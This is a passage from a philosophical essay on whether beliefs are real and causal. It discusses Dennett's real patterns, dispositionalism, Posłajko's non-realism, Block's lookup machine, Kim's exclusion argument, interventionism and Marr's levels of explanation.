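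The third premise is also less secure than eliminativists need it to be. *Neuroscience and everyday life* does describe the mapping of everyday mental concepts onto brain activity as "indirect and divergent". But the studies behind proposals to revise the list of mental functions compared general functions, such as working memory and response inhibition. They did not look for particular beliefs, so they don't show that a search for beliefs has failed.

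### What makes a pattern real

Interpretivists deny that beliefs are inner states, and Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs can still be real. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, you could calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance), but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and ask which move would be best (the intentional stance). People take the intentional stance towards one another all the time. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck, although you could never work this out by tracing the light to his eye and the signals through his nerves. On this view, having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts.

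Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a convenience for whoever is making the prediction. The predictions succeed, he says, because there is a pattern in what people do. To explain what makes a pattern real, he uses six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produced five black bars, and it added varying amounts of random noise to most of the frames. The bars are almost perfect in frame D and speckled in frames A and C, which have 25% noise, but nobody could tell frame F from pure noise.

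You could send any of these frames to someone else by giving the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. For a frame like D, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Picking out one dot in 900 takes about ten bits, so if nine dots are the wrong colour, the list takes about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list would be longer than the dot-by-dot description, but an efficient code could still describe the frame in about 730 bits. If half the dots are wrong, knowing about the bars saves nothing.

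Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of that description. People's eyes and interests affect which patterns they notice, but not which descriptions are shorter. Descriptions of people in terms of beliefs and desires are short and make some mistakes, like a description of a frame of dots that mentions only the bars. A complete physical description would make fewer mistakes, but nobody could use it.

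Dennett gives a more elaborate example from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. In principle, one could use these cells to build a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognized it as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, whereas someone who knew only the rule for the cells would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess is a real pattern in the grid, although there is nothing about chess in the rule.

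Fodor would expect such a clear pattern to come from a process that already contains it, as the bars came from a program for printing bars. Dennett made another set of frames to show that the process need not contain the pattern. He scattered black dots most thickly around five points along the frame, so that black faded gradually into white. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random and gave every dot inside it the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, though no step drew an edge. Similarly, brain processes might be continuous and complicated, and beliefs might seem separate and definite because people report them in separate words.

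Dennett's dot example gives "real pattern" an exact meaning, but nobody has measured how much describing a person in terms of beliefs shortens a complete description of that person. Dennett relies instead on the success of everyday predictions. He points out that astrologers also claim to see patterns, but people get rich by selling horoscopes, not by betting on them. Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a better pattern than folk psychology. Dennett accepts that they might one day, though the pattern would have to be easy enough to use, and he regards Churchland's expectation as a hunch.

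Dennett's view also implies that there may be no fact about which of two sets of beliefs a person really has. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different sets of beliefs to a woman named Ella. They sometimes make different predictions, and each is sometimes wrong, but over the years they do equally well. Dennett thinks this may be such a case, whereas a literal realist would say that Ella's brain contains the answer.

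### The same belief in different heads

Dispositionalists think having a belief is like being soluble. A sugar cube is soluble even while dry, because it would dissolve in water. Schwitzgebel counts tendencies to think and feel as well as the tendencies to behave that Ryle emphasized. On this account, Maxi believes the chocolate is in the cupboard if he tends to go there when he wants some, to say it is there, to be surprised if he finds the cupboard empty, and so on. If he had only some of these tendencies, he might neither quite have the belief nor quite lack it.

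Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs people attribute to one another are not the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He compares them with colours. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different people. In the 2010s, a photograph of a dress spread online because about 60% of people saw it as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black. The colours people see therefore cannot simply be the ways in which surfaces reflect light. Curry thinks that attributed beliefs and inner states come apart in both directions too:

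- People in different inner states can share a belief. In a café, Delia is thinking about work when she orders a coffee and warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is hot. Mo, the barista, knows that it is a French roast from Guatemala at 196°F. Roger calls anything people drink from a mug, and does not know that there are kinds of coffee. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug, but they represent it differently and would draw different conclusions from it.
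- A person in one inner state can have different beliefs for different interpreters. In Curry's version of the story about Ella, she feels no joy and says that she wants to die. Brown takes her at her word. Jones has a theory that evolution prevents people from ever believing that they ought to die, so he thinks she is confused about what she believes. Both know all her tendencies and predict her behaviour equally well. Curry concludes that she has the belief for Brown and lacks it for Jones.

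He extends the argument to brain states. Like Fodor, he thinks one belief can have different physical bases, and he adds that people in identical brain states can have different beliefs if their surroundings differ.

The café example is good evidence that everyday beliefs are coarser than inner states. But a literal realist could reply that Mo, Delia and Roger have three slightly different beliefs that all fit the same English sentence. The example of Ella is less convincing, because we might well say that Jones has a bad theory and is wrong about her. Curry replies that beliefs depend on how people actually interpret one another, whether or not they do it well. Many other interpretivists instead tie beliefs to standards that interpreters share.

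Curry's comparison does reveal a gap in dispositionalism. Delia tends to blow on her coffee, and she tends to sneeze if she puts her mug down near daisies. Only the first tendency is related to believing that the coffee is hot, and dispositionalists have to explain why. Curry answers that the relevant tendencies are those that people who attribute beliefs would recognize as part of that belief. This implies that there would be no believers if nobody attributed beliefs, which is hard to accept if animals had beliefs before any creature could attribute them.

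### Whole persons and brain mechanisms

Dewhurst uses these ideas to answer the threat from neuroscience. He starts from what Francken and Slors call "implicit realism", the assumption that everyday mental concepts pick out states or processes in the brain. Anyone who assumes this will expect neuroscientists either to vindicate the concept of belief or to show that it has to go. Like Bogdan, Dewhurst thinks that literal realists and eliminativists share this mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

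1. For thousands of years, people have used beliefs to predict, explain and influence one another without knowing anything about neurons.
2. When they attribute a belief, they describe how a whole person tends to behave and make no claim about the mechanisms responsible.
3. Neuroscientists study those mechanisms, and should use whatever categories fit them best.
4. The two sets of categories have different purposes, so they do not conflict when they fail to match.

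The second step does not follow from the first. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, yet chemists discovered what water is. *Mind Re-ascribed* (Mölder, 2018) discusses Dennett's comparison of water with dust. Scientists could not discover that dust is really something else, or that there is no dust, because whatever collects behind the books on a shelf is dust. Mölder thinks beliefs are like dust in this respect. He supports this with an example from Scott Sehon, in which someone meets all the ordinary conditions for wanting to watch a baseball game but lacks some hidden property. If a neuroscientist told us that she did not want to watch it, we would suspect him of using "want" in a new sense.

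Dewhurst also recommends his reading because it would protect folk psychology from elimination. That is a reason to hope the reading is true, but not evidence that people mean what he says they mean.

On this view, science can still influence everyday psychology. Some people now say their serotonin is low, and Francken and Slors (2019), in *De Nieuwe Neurofilosofie*, mention managers who say they have many mirror neurons. Mölder accepts that neuroscience could also affect how courts decide whether a defendant had self-control. He thinks in such cases people extend or adjust their concepts without discovering the hidden nature of a mental state.

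In 2003, Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argued, more radically, that psychological words apply to whole persons, and that saying a brain thinks or believes is a category mistake. Ryle's best-known example of such a mistake is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. If Bennett and Hacker are right, neuroscientists who look for beliefs in the brain are making a conceptual mistake, and no experiment could find beliefs there.

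Francken and Slors report the reply that neuroscience may now be a normal setting for such words, and that everyday language keeps changing anyway. The charge is a useful warning against saying that the neurons Jamali and colleagues studied believe something about Tom. But the researchers can say that these neurons carry information about what he could know, and that claim makes sense and might be true. A rule about using the word "believe" cannot settle whether the brain contains states with content, or whether a person's beliefs depend on them.

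### Existing without being real

Studia Semiotyczne's *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a journal issue about a 2024 book of the same name, describes a worry about fictionalism. To treat Maxi as fictional, you have to pretend that he hid some chocolate while not believing that he did. Fictionalists seem to need both pretence and belief to explain what a fiction is, yet they say that such attitudes are not real. They could answer by pointing to what people do, since nobody who hears the story goes to look for the chocolate. But they would have to describe all pretending in terms of behaviour, without relying on what people believe.

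The book was meant to avoid this difficulty. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, his reply to the critics in that issue, Posłajko maintains that beliefs exist but are not real. They exist because it is often true that someone believes something. To be real, they would also have to form a natural kind, a category whose members share many properties beyond those that define it. Predators probably form such a kind because they have more in common than hunting other animals, whereas valves do not because they share nothing of interest beyond what makes them valves.

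Posłajko compares beliefs to heads of state. There are plenty of heads of state, but some are ceremonial and others are almost dictators, so knowing that someone is a head of state tells you little else about them. Similarly, knowing that someone has a particular belief tells you little about what they will do, because that also depends on what else they think and want. In an example from Crispin Wright, two people believe that the sea is cold, but one refuses to bathe and the other plunges in to show off his fortitude.

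Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, replies that people would hardly rely so much on attributing beliefs if it told them so little. A detective who wants to trick a suspect into giving himself away has to keep track of what the suspect thinks. Zawidzki also notes that money, which Fodor used as an example, is a natural kind in economics, although what counts as money depends on what people believe and prefer. He suggests two mechanisms that might make believers alike:

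- Natural selection tends to produce well-designed creatures, whose behaviour we can predict by assuming that they act rationally on their beliefs and desires.
- Communities hold people to what they say. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is also committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and others will correct her if she denies it.

Curry also thinks that social practices could make beliefs a natural kind. He argues that correctly attributing beliefs lets people make many successful predictions. Posłajko answers that an attribution can be correct without being much use for prediction, as when someone is correctly called a head of state. He adds that people may predict one another mainly by processes that do not involve attributing beliefs.

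Posłajko admits that the question is open, and his argument relies on a lack of evidence for surprising generalizations about beliefs. But Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment provides some evidence. Volunteers who were paid less to praise a boring task came to like it more. This is surprising, and hard to explain without mentioning what they thought. Wright's example does not show that beliefs are useless for prediction either. A belief predicts little without a desire, but physicists also need to know more than an object's mass to predict its acceleration.

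The critics also disagree about how much depends on natural kinds. Witold Hensel objects that a realist can always give up a claim about beliefs, such as that they are sentences in the head, and still say that belief is a real kind. Posłajko replies that philosophers care whether any states both have propositional content and cause behaviour, and that anything else people call "beliefs" would hardly interest them. So his dispute with literal realists is mainly about inner causes.

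### Are ordinary people literal realists?

Dewhurst's argument depends on what people mean when they attribute beliefs. If they mean to describe inner causes, then folk psychology does conflict with neuroscience, and he is proposing to remove the conflict by changing folk psychology.

Posłajko thinks people, at least in contemporary Western culture, treat beliefs as inner causes. People say that Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her, and "because" usually introduces a cause. Bantegnie, a dispositionalist, disagrees, pointing out that we also say a room became cooler because its air molecules lost kinetic energy, although this only restates what cooling is. Posłajko does not find this comparison helpful, since someone who has a reason to act may still not act, whereas the air cannot lose that energy without cooling. He concedes that neither side has a quick argument.

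Studia Semiotyczne also includes two papers that question his reading on empirical grounds. Annemarie Kalis surveys anthropological and linguistic research and finds that people explain actions in very different ways across cultures, often without mentioning inner causes. Joanna Komorowska-Mach draws on developmental psychology to argue that people understand one another's perspectives as a whole, and that language then makes them divide this understanding into separate beliefs. Posłajko accepts much of this. If people elsewhere manage without attributing inner causes, their success cannot be evidence that such causes exist. But he thinks people who talk in terms of separate beliefs tend to infer that something inside the person corresponds to each belief.

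How people react to mistakes suggests that they don't treat beliefs only as causes. If you think you have COVID and you test negative, you should normally give up the idea. But if a friend says that his team will lose and then bets on it to win, Zawidzki points out that you need not conclude he never believed it would lose. You can ask him to explain himself or to change his bet. Zawidzki still accepts that people seem to regard beliefs as concrete causes. He concludes that the everyday concept is inconsistent and that any systematic theory of belief will have to revise it.

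This evidence is mostly about how people talk, and it does not settle the matter. The example of Inspector Clouseau supports Posłajko, because most of us assume there is a fact about which of Clouseau's two beliefs led him to suspect the butler. But even if people are literal realists, they may be wrong about only one aspect of belief. Posłajko thinks people decide whether someone has a belief from what that person says and does, and only then infer an inner state. Neuroscientists could refute that inference, and most attributions of belief would still be true. In *Belief*, Mölder argues that one can be an anti-realist about beliefs without revising the everyday concept at all.

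### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that raises a problem for anyone who defines beliefs by behaviour. It works like this:

1. People can type only so fast, so there is a finite, though enormous, number of possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. Programmers list all those in which one side, the machine's, makes sense throughout.
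3. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line.

The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but it would only be looking things up. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. The same seems to apply to beliefs. If a robot looked up its movements in a similar list and walked to the cupboard whenever Maxi would, most of us would deny that it believed there was chocolate inside.

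Nobody could build such a machine, because the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But an account of what it is to have a belief should also cover imaginary cases, and Dennett himself relies on one when he describes a chess player in the Game of Life. His test for real patterns does not exclude the machine either, because its behaviour could be described in terms of beliefs as briefly as a person's, despite the size of the list.

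The problem is worst for Dewhurst, who writes that in attributing mental states "we are doing no more than saying" how someone is disposed to behave. Schwitzgebel has a better answer, since he holds that belief also requires tendencies to think and feel, which the machine presumably lacks. Curry could say that the machine has beliefs relative to someone who takes it for a person, but not relative to someone who knows about the list.

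If our reason for denying that the machine has beliefs is how it works, then attributing a belief to someone implies at least that they are not looking everything up. That is a claim about what goes on inside them, and neuroscientists could in principle discover that it is false. In practice this is not a threat, because a brain is much too small to hold the list. So folk psychology does make a claim about brains here, and it is safe on this point because the claim is true.

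### What immunity costs

Dewhurst says that folk psychology is "in principle not vulnerable to scientific refutation" as long as people keep behaving in the right ways. Critics can object that this makes its explanations empty. If Maxi's belief is just a tendency to act as if the chocolate were in the cupboard, then saying he opened the cupboard because of his belief just means he did it because he tends to do such things. Similarly, a student in a Molière play explains that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so.

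Dispositionalists can answer that a belief involves many tendencies, so when we attribute one to Maxi, we predict much more than that he will open the cupboard. These predictions can be wrong, so on Dewhurst's reading, evidence about what people do can still count against an attribution, even though discoveries about mechanisms cannot.

An interpreter could still protect any attribution by adding another. If Maxi goes to the refrigerator, for example, the interpreter could suggest that he wants to mislead his sister. Dennett's test limits this strategy because each added attribution makes the description longer. If every action needs a new one, the description is no shorter than a list of everything Maxi did, so it no longer describes a pattern.

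But tendencies do not explain everything people want beliefs to explain. Clouseau had all the tendencies that go with each of his two beliefs. If only one belief led him to suspect the butler, his tendencies may not reveal which, and we would have to find out how he reached his conclusion. Neuroscientists might then discover that his brain did not use either belief separately. To keep folk psychology completely safe from neuroscience, Dewhurst would have to say that everyday explanations never depend on such facts.

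## Can beliefs cause behaviour if they are not brain states?

Imagine that Maxi is a real boy. His arm moves towards the cupboard because his muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and those neurons fire because other neurons fired before them. A literal realist can place Maxi's belief about the chocolate somewhere in this chain. Dennett, Schwitzgebel and Dewhurst deny that the belief is an inner state, so they seem to leave it no causal role. If Maxi's arm would have moved in the same way without the belief, calling the belief real seems to add nothing.

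In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* (2017), Eronen takes the main objection to Dennett's view to be that beliefs, as Dennett understands them, do not cause behaviour. Dennett at first accepted that they do not. He later wrote in a footnote to *Real Patterns* that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has "ipso facto discovered a causal power", which researchers could test by manipulating variables. But he never connected this remark to a theory of causation, and he needed one because some patterns are predictive without being causal, as when a falling barometer predicts a storm.

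The question matters because people usually assume that reasons are causes. Mary may believe that smoking is bad for her and still quit only to save money. Many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, think her health was her reason only if her belief about it caused her to quit. In the issue of Studia Semiotyczne on Posłajko's book, Piotr Kozak goes further, arguing that we can judge an action rational or irrational only if the person's beliefs caused it.

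### The exclusion argument

Philosophers once asked how an immaterial mind could move a body. Few of them now believe in immaterial minds, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains, the problem has returned as a question about mental properties. Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version, the exclusion argument, which Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, compress into one sentence. Applied to Maxi, it has five steps:

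1. Maxi's belief is not identical to any physical state.
2. The belief supervenes on physical states, which means that it cannot change unless something physical changes too.
3. Every physical event, including the movement of Maxi's arm, has a sufficient physical cause.
4. Actions do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death would if two bullets struck at once and either would have killed.
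5. So Maxi's belief does not cause his arm to move.

Someone who identifies beliefs with brain states can reject the first step, but Dewhurst cannot. Fodor cannot either, because his inner sentences need not match any type of neural state. Locating beliefs inside the head therefore solves the problem only if they are also identical to something physical there.

The five steps include no account of what a cause is. Raatikainen (2018) argues that Kim's premises do not fit well with any systematic view of causation. Philosophers have most often answered Kim by adopting one such view, interventionism, and checking whether his conclusion still follows.

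### What an intervention is

The philosopher James Woodward set out interventionism in 2003. On this account of causation, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probability of *Y*, while every other variable not on the path from *X* to *Y* stays the same.

Most of the work is in defining an intervention. Suppose you want to know whether barometer readings cause storms. Both depend on atmospheric pressure, so low readings and storms go together. If you push the needle down with your finger, no storm follows. But if you first checked the pressure and pushed the needle down only when the pressure was low, storms would follow, and you might wrongly conclude that the needle causes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that exclude mistakes like this one:

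- The intervention alone determines the value of *X*, and cuts *X* off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*. A doctor who hands out a useless drug may help patients by raising their hopes, so handing it out is not a proper intervention on whether they take the drug.
- Nothing that affects *Y* by a route bypassing *X* causes the intervention. Checking the pressure first breaks this rule.
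- The intervention leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any on the path through *X*.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting *X* to a value, as opposed to observing that it has that value. The probability of a storm given a low reading is high, but the probability of a storm given do(low reading) is just the usual probability of a storm. One can then measure the effect of *X* on *Y* by a difference:

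effect = P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) − P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*′)).

The intervention does not have to be one that people can carry out. We cannot move the moon, but we can say that its gravity causes the tides, because Newton's theory lets us work out what the tides would do if its pull were different. The definition uses causal words, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. It is still useful, because you can check whether something is an intervention on *X* without already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*.

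### Changing what someone believes

Eronen argues that beliefs of Dennett's kind can be causes by this definition. In his example, Jim tells Jane that he is going to get a cup of coffee, and she predicts that he will walk to the kitchen. She can also predict that he would have gone to the cafeteria if he had thought the kitchen was out of coffee. Her predictions work because what Jim does depends on what he believes, so changing his belief could change where he goes. None of this requires the belief to be an object in Jim's brain. Woodward's examples of causes include a newspaper's editorial policy, which can change how people vote.

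Eronen thinks psychologists already intervene on beliefs, and he cites the misinformation experiments of Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues. In his example, participants watch a video in which a pickpocket in a black hat steals a wallet. They later receive false information that the hat was red, and when asked about the theft, they say it was red. If the researchers randomly choose who receives the false information, and the groups are large enough, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

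Random assignment shows that the false information changed the reports. Saying that it did so by changing what people believed about the hat requires a further assumption. A participant could remember a black hat and say "red" because she supposes that the researchers know better. That would break the rule about routes that bypass *X*, though the route would still pass through a belief about the researchers. An eliminativist would say that no beliefs were involved, and that the words changed participants' brains, which then produced different words.

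Eronen assumes that attributing beliefs predicts behaviour well. He uses the experiment to argue that beliefs could still be causes if they are real patterns and not brain states. The experiment does not refute the eliminativist, and Eronen does not intend it to.

### Four ways to believe one thing

An invented example can show how a belief and a brain state could both cause behaviour. Suppose that three groups of neurons, A, B and C, affect where Maxi looks, and that each group is either active or quiet, which gives eight possible combinations. When at least two groups are active, Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the cupboard. Otherwise, he believes that it is in the refrigerator. Philosophers say that each combination *realizes* the belief that goes with it.

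| Active groups | Number of combinations | Maxi's belief | Chance that he opens the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Refrigerator | 10% |
| One | 3 | Refrigerator | 10% |
| Two | 3 | Cupboard | 90% |
| Three | 1 | Cupboard | 90% |

If you change Maxi's belief from the refrigerator to the cupboard, the chance that he opens the cupboard rises from 10% to 90%. This effect is the same whichever combinations realize the two beliefs. If you swap one realizer of the cupboard belief for another, for instance by changing the active pair from A and B to B and C, the chance stays at 90%.

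Now suppose you change only group A. If exactly one of the other two groups is active, activating A raises the chance that Maxi goes to the cupboard by 80 percentage points. If both are active, or neither is, A makes no difference. So A is a cause of what Maxi does, but its effect depends on the other groups, while the belief's effect does not. Someone who wanted to get Maxi to the cupboard would learn more from the table's third column than from a recording of group A. The complete neural state is a cause too. On Woodward's definition, neural causes and beliefs do not compete, because calling both causes only means that changing either would change the action.

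Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the right answer to Kim but thinks that some of its defenders, including Woodward, are distracted by questions about multiple realizers. The belief would indeed make a difference even if it had only one realizer, but having several explains why it can be better to cite the belief than any one of them.

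The example assumes that all the realizers of a belief have the same effect. Suppose instead that Maxi opened the cupboard 90% of the time with two groups active but only 40% of the time with all three. Then there would be no single answer to what he would do if he believed the chocolate was in the cupboard. Some statisticians regard a causal claim as unclear when different ways of changing the cause give different results. Eronen treats it as an open empirical question whether real beliefs behave like the ones in the table.

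The table would also prove nothing if we had sorted the combinations into beliefs only by how often Maxi opened the cupboard. The belief would then cause the action by definition, which explains nothing. We need other evidence of the belief, such as what Maxi says or whether an empty cupboard surprises him. Eronen has a similar requirement, which he calls robustness. He thinks we should count something as real if we can detect, measure or produce it in several independent ways, since they are unlikely all to be wrong. He draws a comparison with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuation in the pressure difference between the low near Iceland and the high near the Azores. Climate scientists find it in many separate measurements and models, although nobody could trace its relationship to the movements of individual air molecules.

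The robustness criterion also has to exclude thermostats. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it "believes" the room is cold, and Eronen worries that his account may make this a real belief with real effects. He replies that we have no clear idea how to intervene on a thermostat's beliefs, but warming its sensor with your hand seems a very clear way to do so. He gives a better reply about chess computers, which is that their supposed beliefs are unlikely to show up in many independent ways and so are robust only to a low degree.

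### Can anyone change a belief and leave the neurons alone?

In the table, the only way to change Maxi's belief is to change A, B or C. But these groups also cause him to open the cupboard, and an intervention on the belief should leave the other causes of the action unchanged. Perhaps the belief is like the useless drug and has no effect, while the neurons that come with it are like the raised hopes and cause the action.

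Michael Baumgartner turned this thought into an argument that interventionism itself excludes beliefs as causes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya have developed what they consider the strongest version. It needs neither the third nor the fourth step of Kim's argument, so it works even if some physical events have no sufficient physical cause. Its main line is this:

1. Suppose that Maxi's belief causes his action. Then some intervention on the belief would change the action.
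2. Because the belief supervenes on his neurons, the intervention must change them as well.
3. The neurons also cause the action, since setting them directly to the same states would change it in the same way.
4. The neurons do not affect the action by way of the belief, so they are a cause on a separate path.
5. Nothing counts as an intervention on the belief if it also changes a cause on a separate path. So there are no interventions on the belief, and it is not a cause.

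Woodward and Eronen respond by dropping the requirement that an intervention on *X* leave a variable unchanged when that variable is related to *X* by supervenience, definition or composition rather than by causation. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the usual exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

Eronen points out that every science above basic physics needs this exception, which would be suspicious if it were made only to rescue beliefs. Nobody can change a newspaper's editorial policy without changing something physical, or alter the North Atlantic Oscillation without changing the paths of air molecules. Under the old rule, neither the policy nor the oscillation could cause anything unless it was identical to some lower-level variable.

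The exception also fits the purpose of the rule. Researchers control for a patient's hopes because a patient can have the hopes without the drug, or the drug without the hopes, and comparing these cases shows which one works. They cannot make such a comparison between a belief and the neurons that realize it.

Baumgartner examines revisions of this kind in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. According to Eronen, Baumgartner objects that under the new rules, anything that supervenes on a cause automatically counts as a cause of the same effects. This makes it impossible for a belief to have no effects, so defenders of mental causation would win by stipulation.

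Eronen replies that this seems true only if one imagines that a belief supervenes on a single neural variable. Suppose, for example, that group A also makes Maxi's eyelid twitch. If A and B are both active, quietening either one removes his belief about the cupboard, but only quietening A stops the twitch. The belief therefore has no reliable effect on the twitch, although it supervenes on neural activity that does.

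This reply depends on a strict reading of the definition. If *some* intervention on the belief is enough, then quietening A counts, the belief causes the twitch, and Baumgartner is right. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what would happen under an intervention is most naturally read as a claim about *all* interventions that set the variable to that value. On that reading, the belief causes Maxi to open the cupboard but does not cause the twitch, which is the result Eronen wants.

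Eronen concedes that once we knew how all the variables in a brain were related, no further experiment could tell us whether a belief caused the behaviour or merely accompanied the cause. Baumgartner is right to that extent. But we need many experiments to discover whether a stable pattern links beliefs to actions, and there might not have been one.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya prefer to replace strict supervenience with a probabilistic kind, in which a person's physical state makes a belief likely without guaranteeing it. The belief could then, in principle, change while the neurons stayed the same. This blocks the argument, but it requires us to accept more than the exception for supervenience does, and it is an odd solution for a dispositionalist. If Maxi's belief consists in how he tends to act, think and feel, it is hard to see how he could lose it when nothing physical about him or his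 surroundings has changed.

### Explaining an action without producing it

In 1990 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a way to keep beliefs in explanations of behaviour even if Kim is right about what causes it. Suppose a sealed flask of water cracks as the water boils. A particular molecule, or a few of them, broke the glass by striking it hard enough at a weak point. The water's temperature explains the crack even though it did not strike the glass, because at that temperature some molecule or other was almost bound to hit hard enough.

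Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the crack. A running computer program ensures that something in the machine will do what is needed, though the program itself does not push electrons around. In the same way, Maxi's belief would ensure that some combination of neurons was active that would take him to the cupboard. The explanation that mentions his belief contains information that the neural one lacks. If we know only that A and B were active, we do not know that he would still have gone to the cupboard with B and C.

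Eronen notes that the philosopher Marc Slors had already used Jackson and Pettit's idea to defend beliefs of Dennett's kind. The two defences give nearly the same account of what happens in Maxi's head. They differ over whether the belief is itself a cause, which depends on whether a cause has to produce its effect or only make a difference to it. When a plant dies because a gardener failed to water it, no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. Interventionists still count the failure as a cause, because watering would have saved the plant, but philosophers who think that causes must transfer energy or something similar disagree.

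Jackson and Pettit's account is the safer choice for someone who thinks that only producers are causes, because it needs neither Woodward's definition nor the exception for supervenience. But the same person should be careful about saying that neurons alone cause behaviour. A neuron fires because charged atoms cross its membrane. If molecules rather than temperature cause the glass to break, then by the same reasoning atoms rather than neurons cause behaviour, and the original objection to beliefs applies equally to neuroscience.

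### Which belief made the difference?

For Eronen, a belief is a real cause if it helps to predict much behaviour, is robust, and meets the conditions of interventionism. A belief can meet all three criteria without having a location in the brain. The table lists three groups of neurons, but Maxi's belief is not in any of them. It would be the same belief if the groups were scattered across the cortex or if there were three hundred of them. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, Woodward now presents interventionism as a contribution to scientific method, not metaphysics, so it would be a mistake to expect it to settle what beliefs are made of.

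It is compatible even with the view that beliefs have no content. In Studia Semiotyczne, Amir Horowitz argues that people do have the inner states that folk psychology tracks, and that these states help to cause behaviour, but that they are structures that are not about anything. When participants in a misinformation experiment switch from "black" to "red", Horowitz can say that one structure replaced another and caused a different report.

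Woodward's definition also doesn't describe a mechanism, as the case of Inspector Clouseau shows. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and either belief is enough to make him suspect the butler. If you convinced him that the train still runs, he would go on suspecting the butler because of the hotel. But Woodward's definition lets us hold other variables fixed at values we choose. If we keep Clouseau convinced that the hotel is open, changing his mind about the train changes whether he suspects the butler. So the belief about the train counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the belief about the hotel.

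That answer is correct but leaves open which belief Clouseau used. Gebharter and Sekatskaya point out that interventionism is primarily about causation between types of event, and needs further definitions to cover what caused what on a particular occasion. Applying those definitions would require facts about the steps between Clouseau's beliefs and his suspicion. In *Mechanisms revisited* (Woodward 2011), the information that describes a mechanism is also about what makes a difference to what, organized in space and time. To find Clouseau's mechanism, neuroscientists would have to intervene on one stage after another inside his head. Dewhurst can therefore say that both beliefs are causes without making any claim about the brain, but to say that the belief about the train made Clouseau suspect the butler, he has to wait for the neuroscientists' results.

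## Can computational models connect beliefs and desires with brain activity?

To find out which belief made Clouseau suspect the butler, neuroscientists would need to know what brain activity to expect for each way he could have reached that suspicion. Everyday explanations are too vague for this. We can explain that Maxi goes to the cupboard because he wants the chocolate and believes it is there, but we can't infer from this how much activity to expect in any part of his brain, or when. Computational models replace "believes" and "wants" with numbers that change from moment to moment, and researchers can check whether brain activity changes with them.

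### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register:

- The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, and why. A cash register adds up prices, because addition gives shoppers the same total whatever order they unpack their baskets in.
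- The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents things and what steps it takes. One register might add decimal digits and another binary ones.
- The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

The computational problem in theory of mind is to infer from people's behaviour what they believe and want. Theory-theorists and simulation theorists disagree mainly about the algorithm people use to solve this problem, while scans of the mentalizing network are evidence about how the brain implements it.

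In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that these levels depend on one another more than Fodor supposed. They think that psychologists who explain an ability by dividing it into steps are sketching a mechanism with most of its parts left out. For example, an explanation of how children pass the false-belief test might include the steps "remember what Maxi saw" and "set aside what you know". The explanation is correct only if something in the brain carries out these steps, and incomplete until neuroscientists discover what does so and how.

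Defenders of psychology's autonomy reply that leaving out the parts can improve an explanation. Someone who asks why the bill came to £12 needs to know the prices, not how the gears are arranged. A single step might also involve many parts of the brain, each of which contributes to other steps. Dewhurst sides with Piccinini and Craver but cites a dissenting 2018 paper by Knoll.

Piccinini and Craver can accept both points in this reply, since a mechanism's parts can be scattered and a sketch can omit whatever doesn't matter for its purpose. They deny only that an explanation in terms of steps could be true regardless of what neuroscientists found. They are right, because if nothing in children's brains set aside what the children themselves know, an explanation that relied on this step would be false. An explanation at the computational level requires fewer assumptions, because it specifies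 no steps.

### Working backwards from an action

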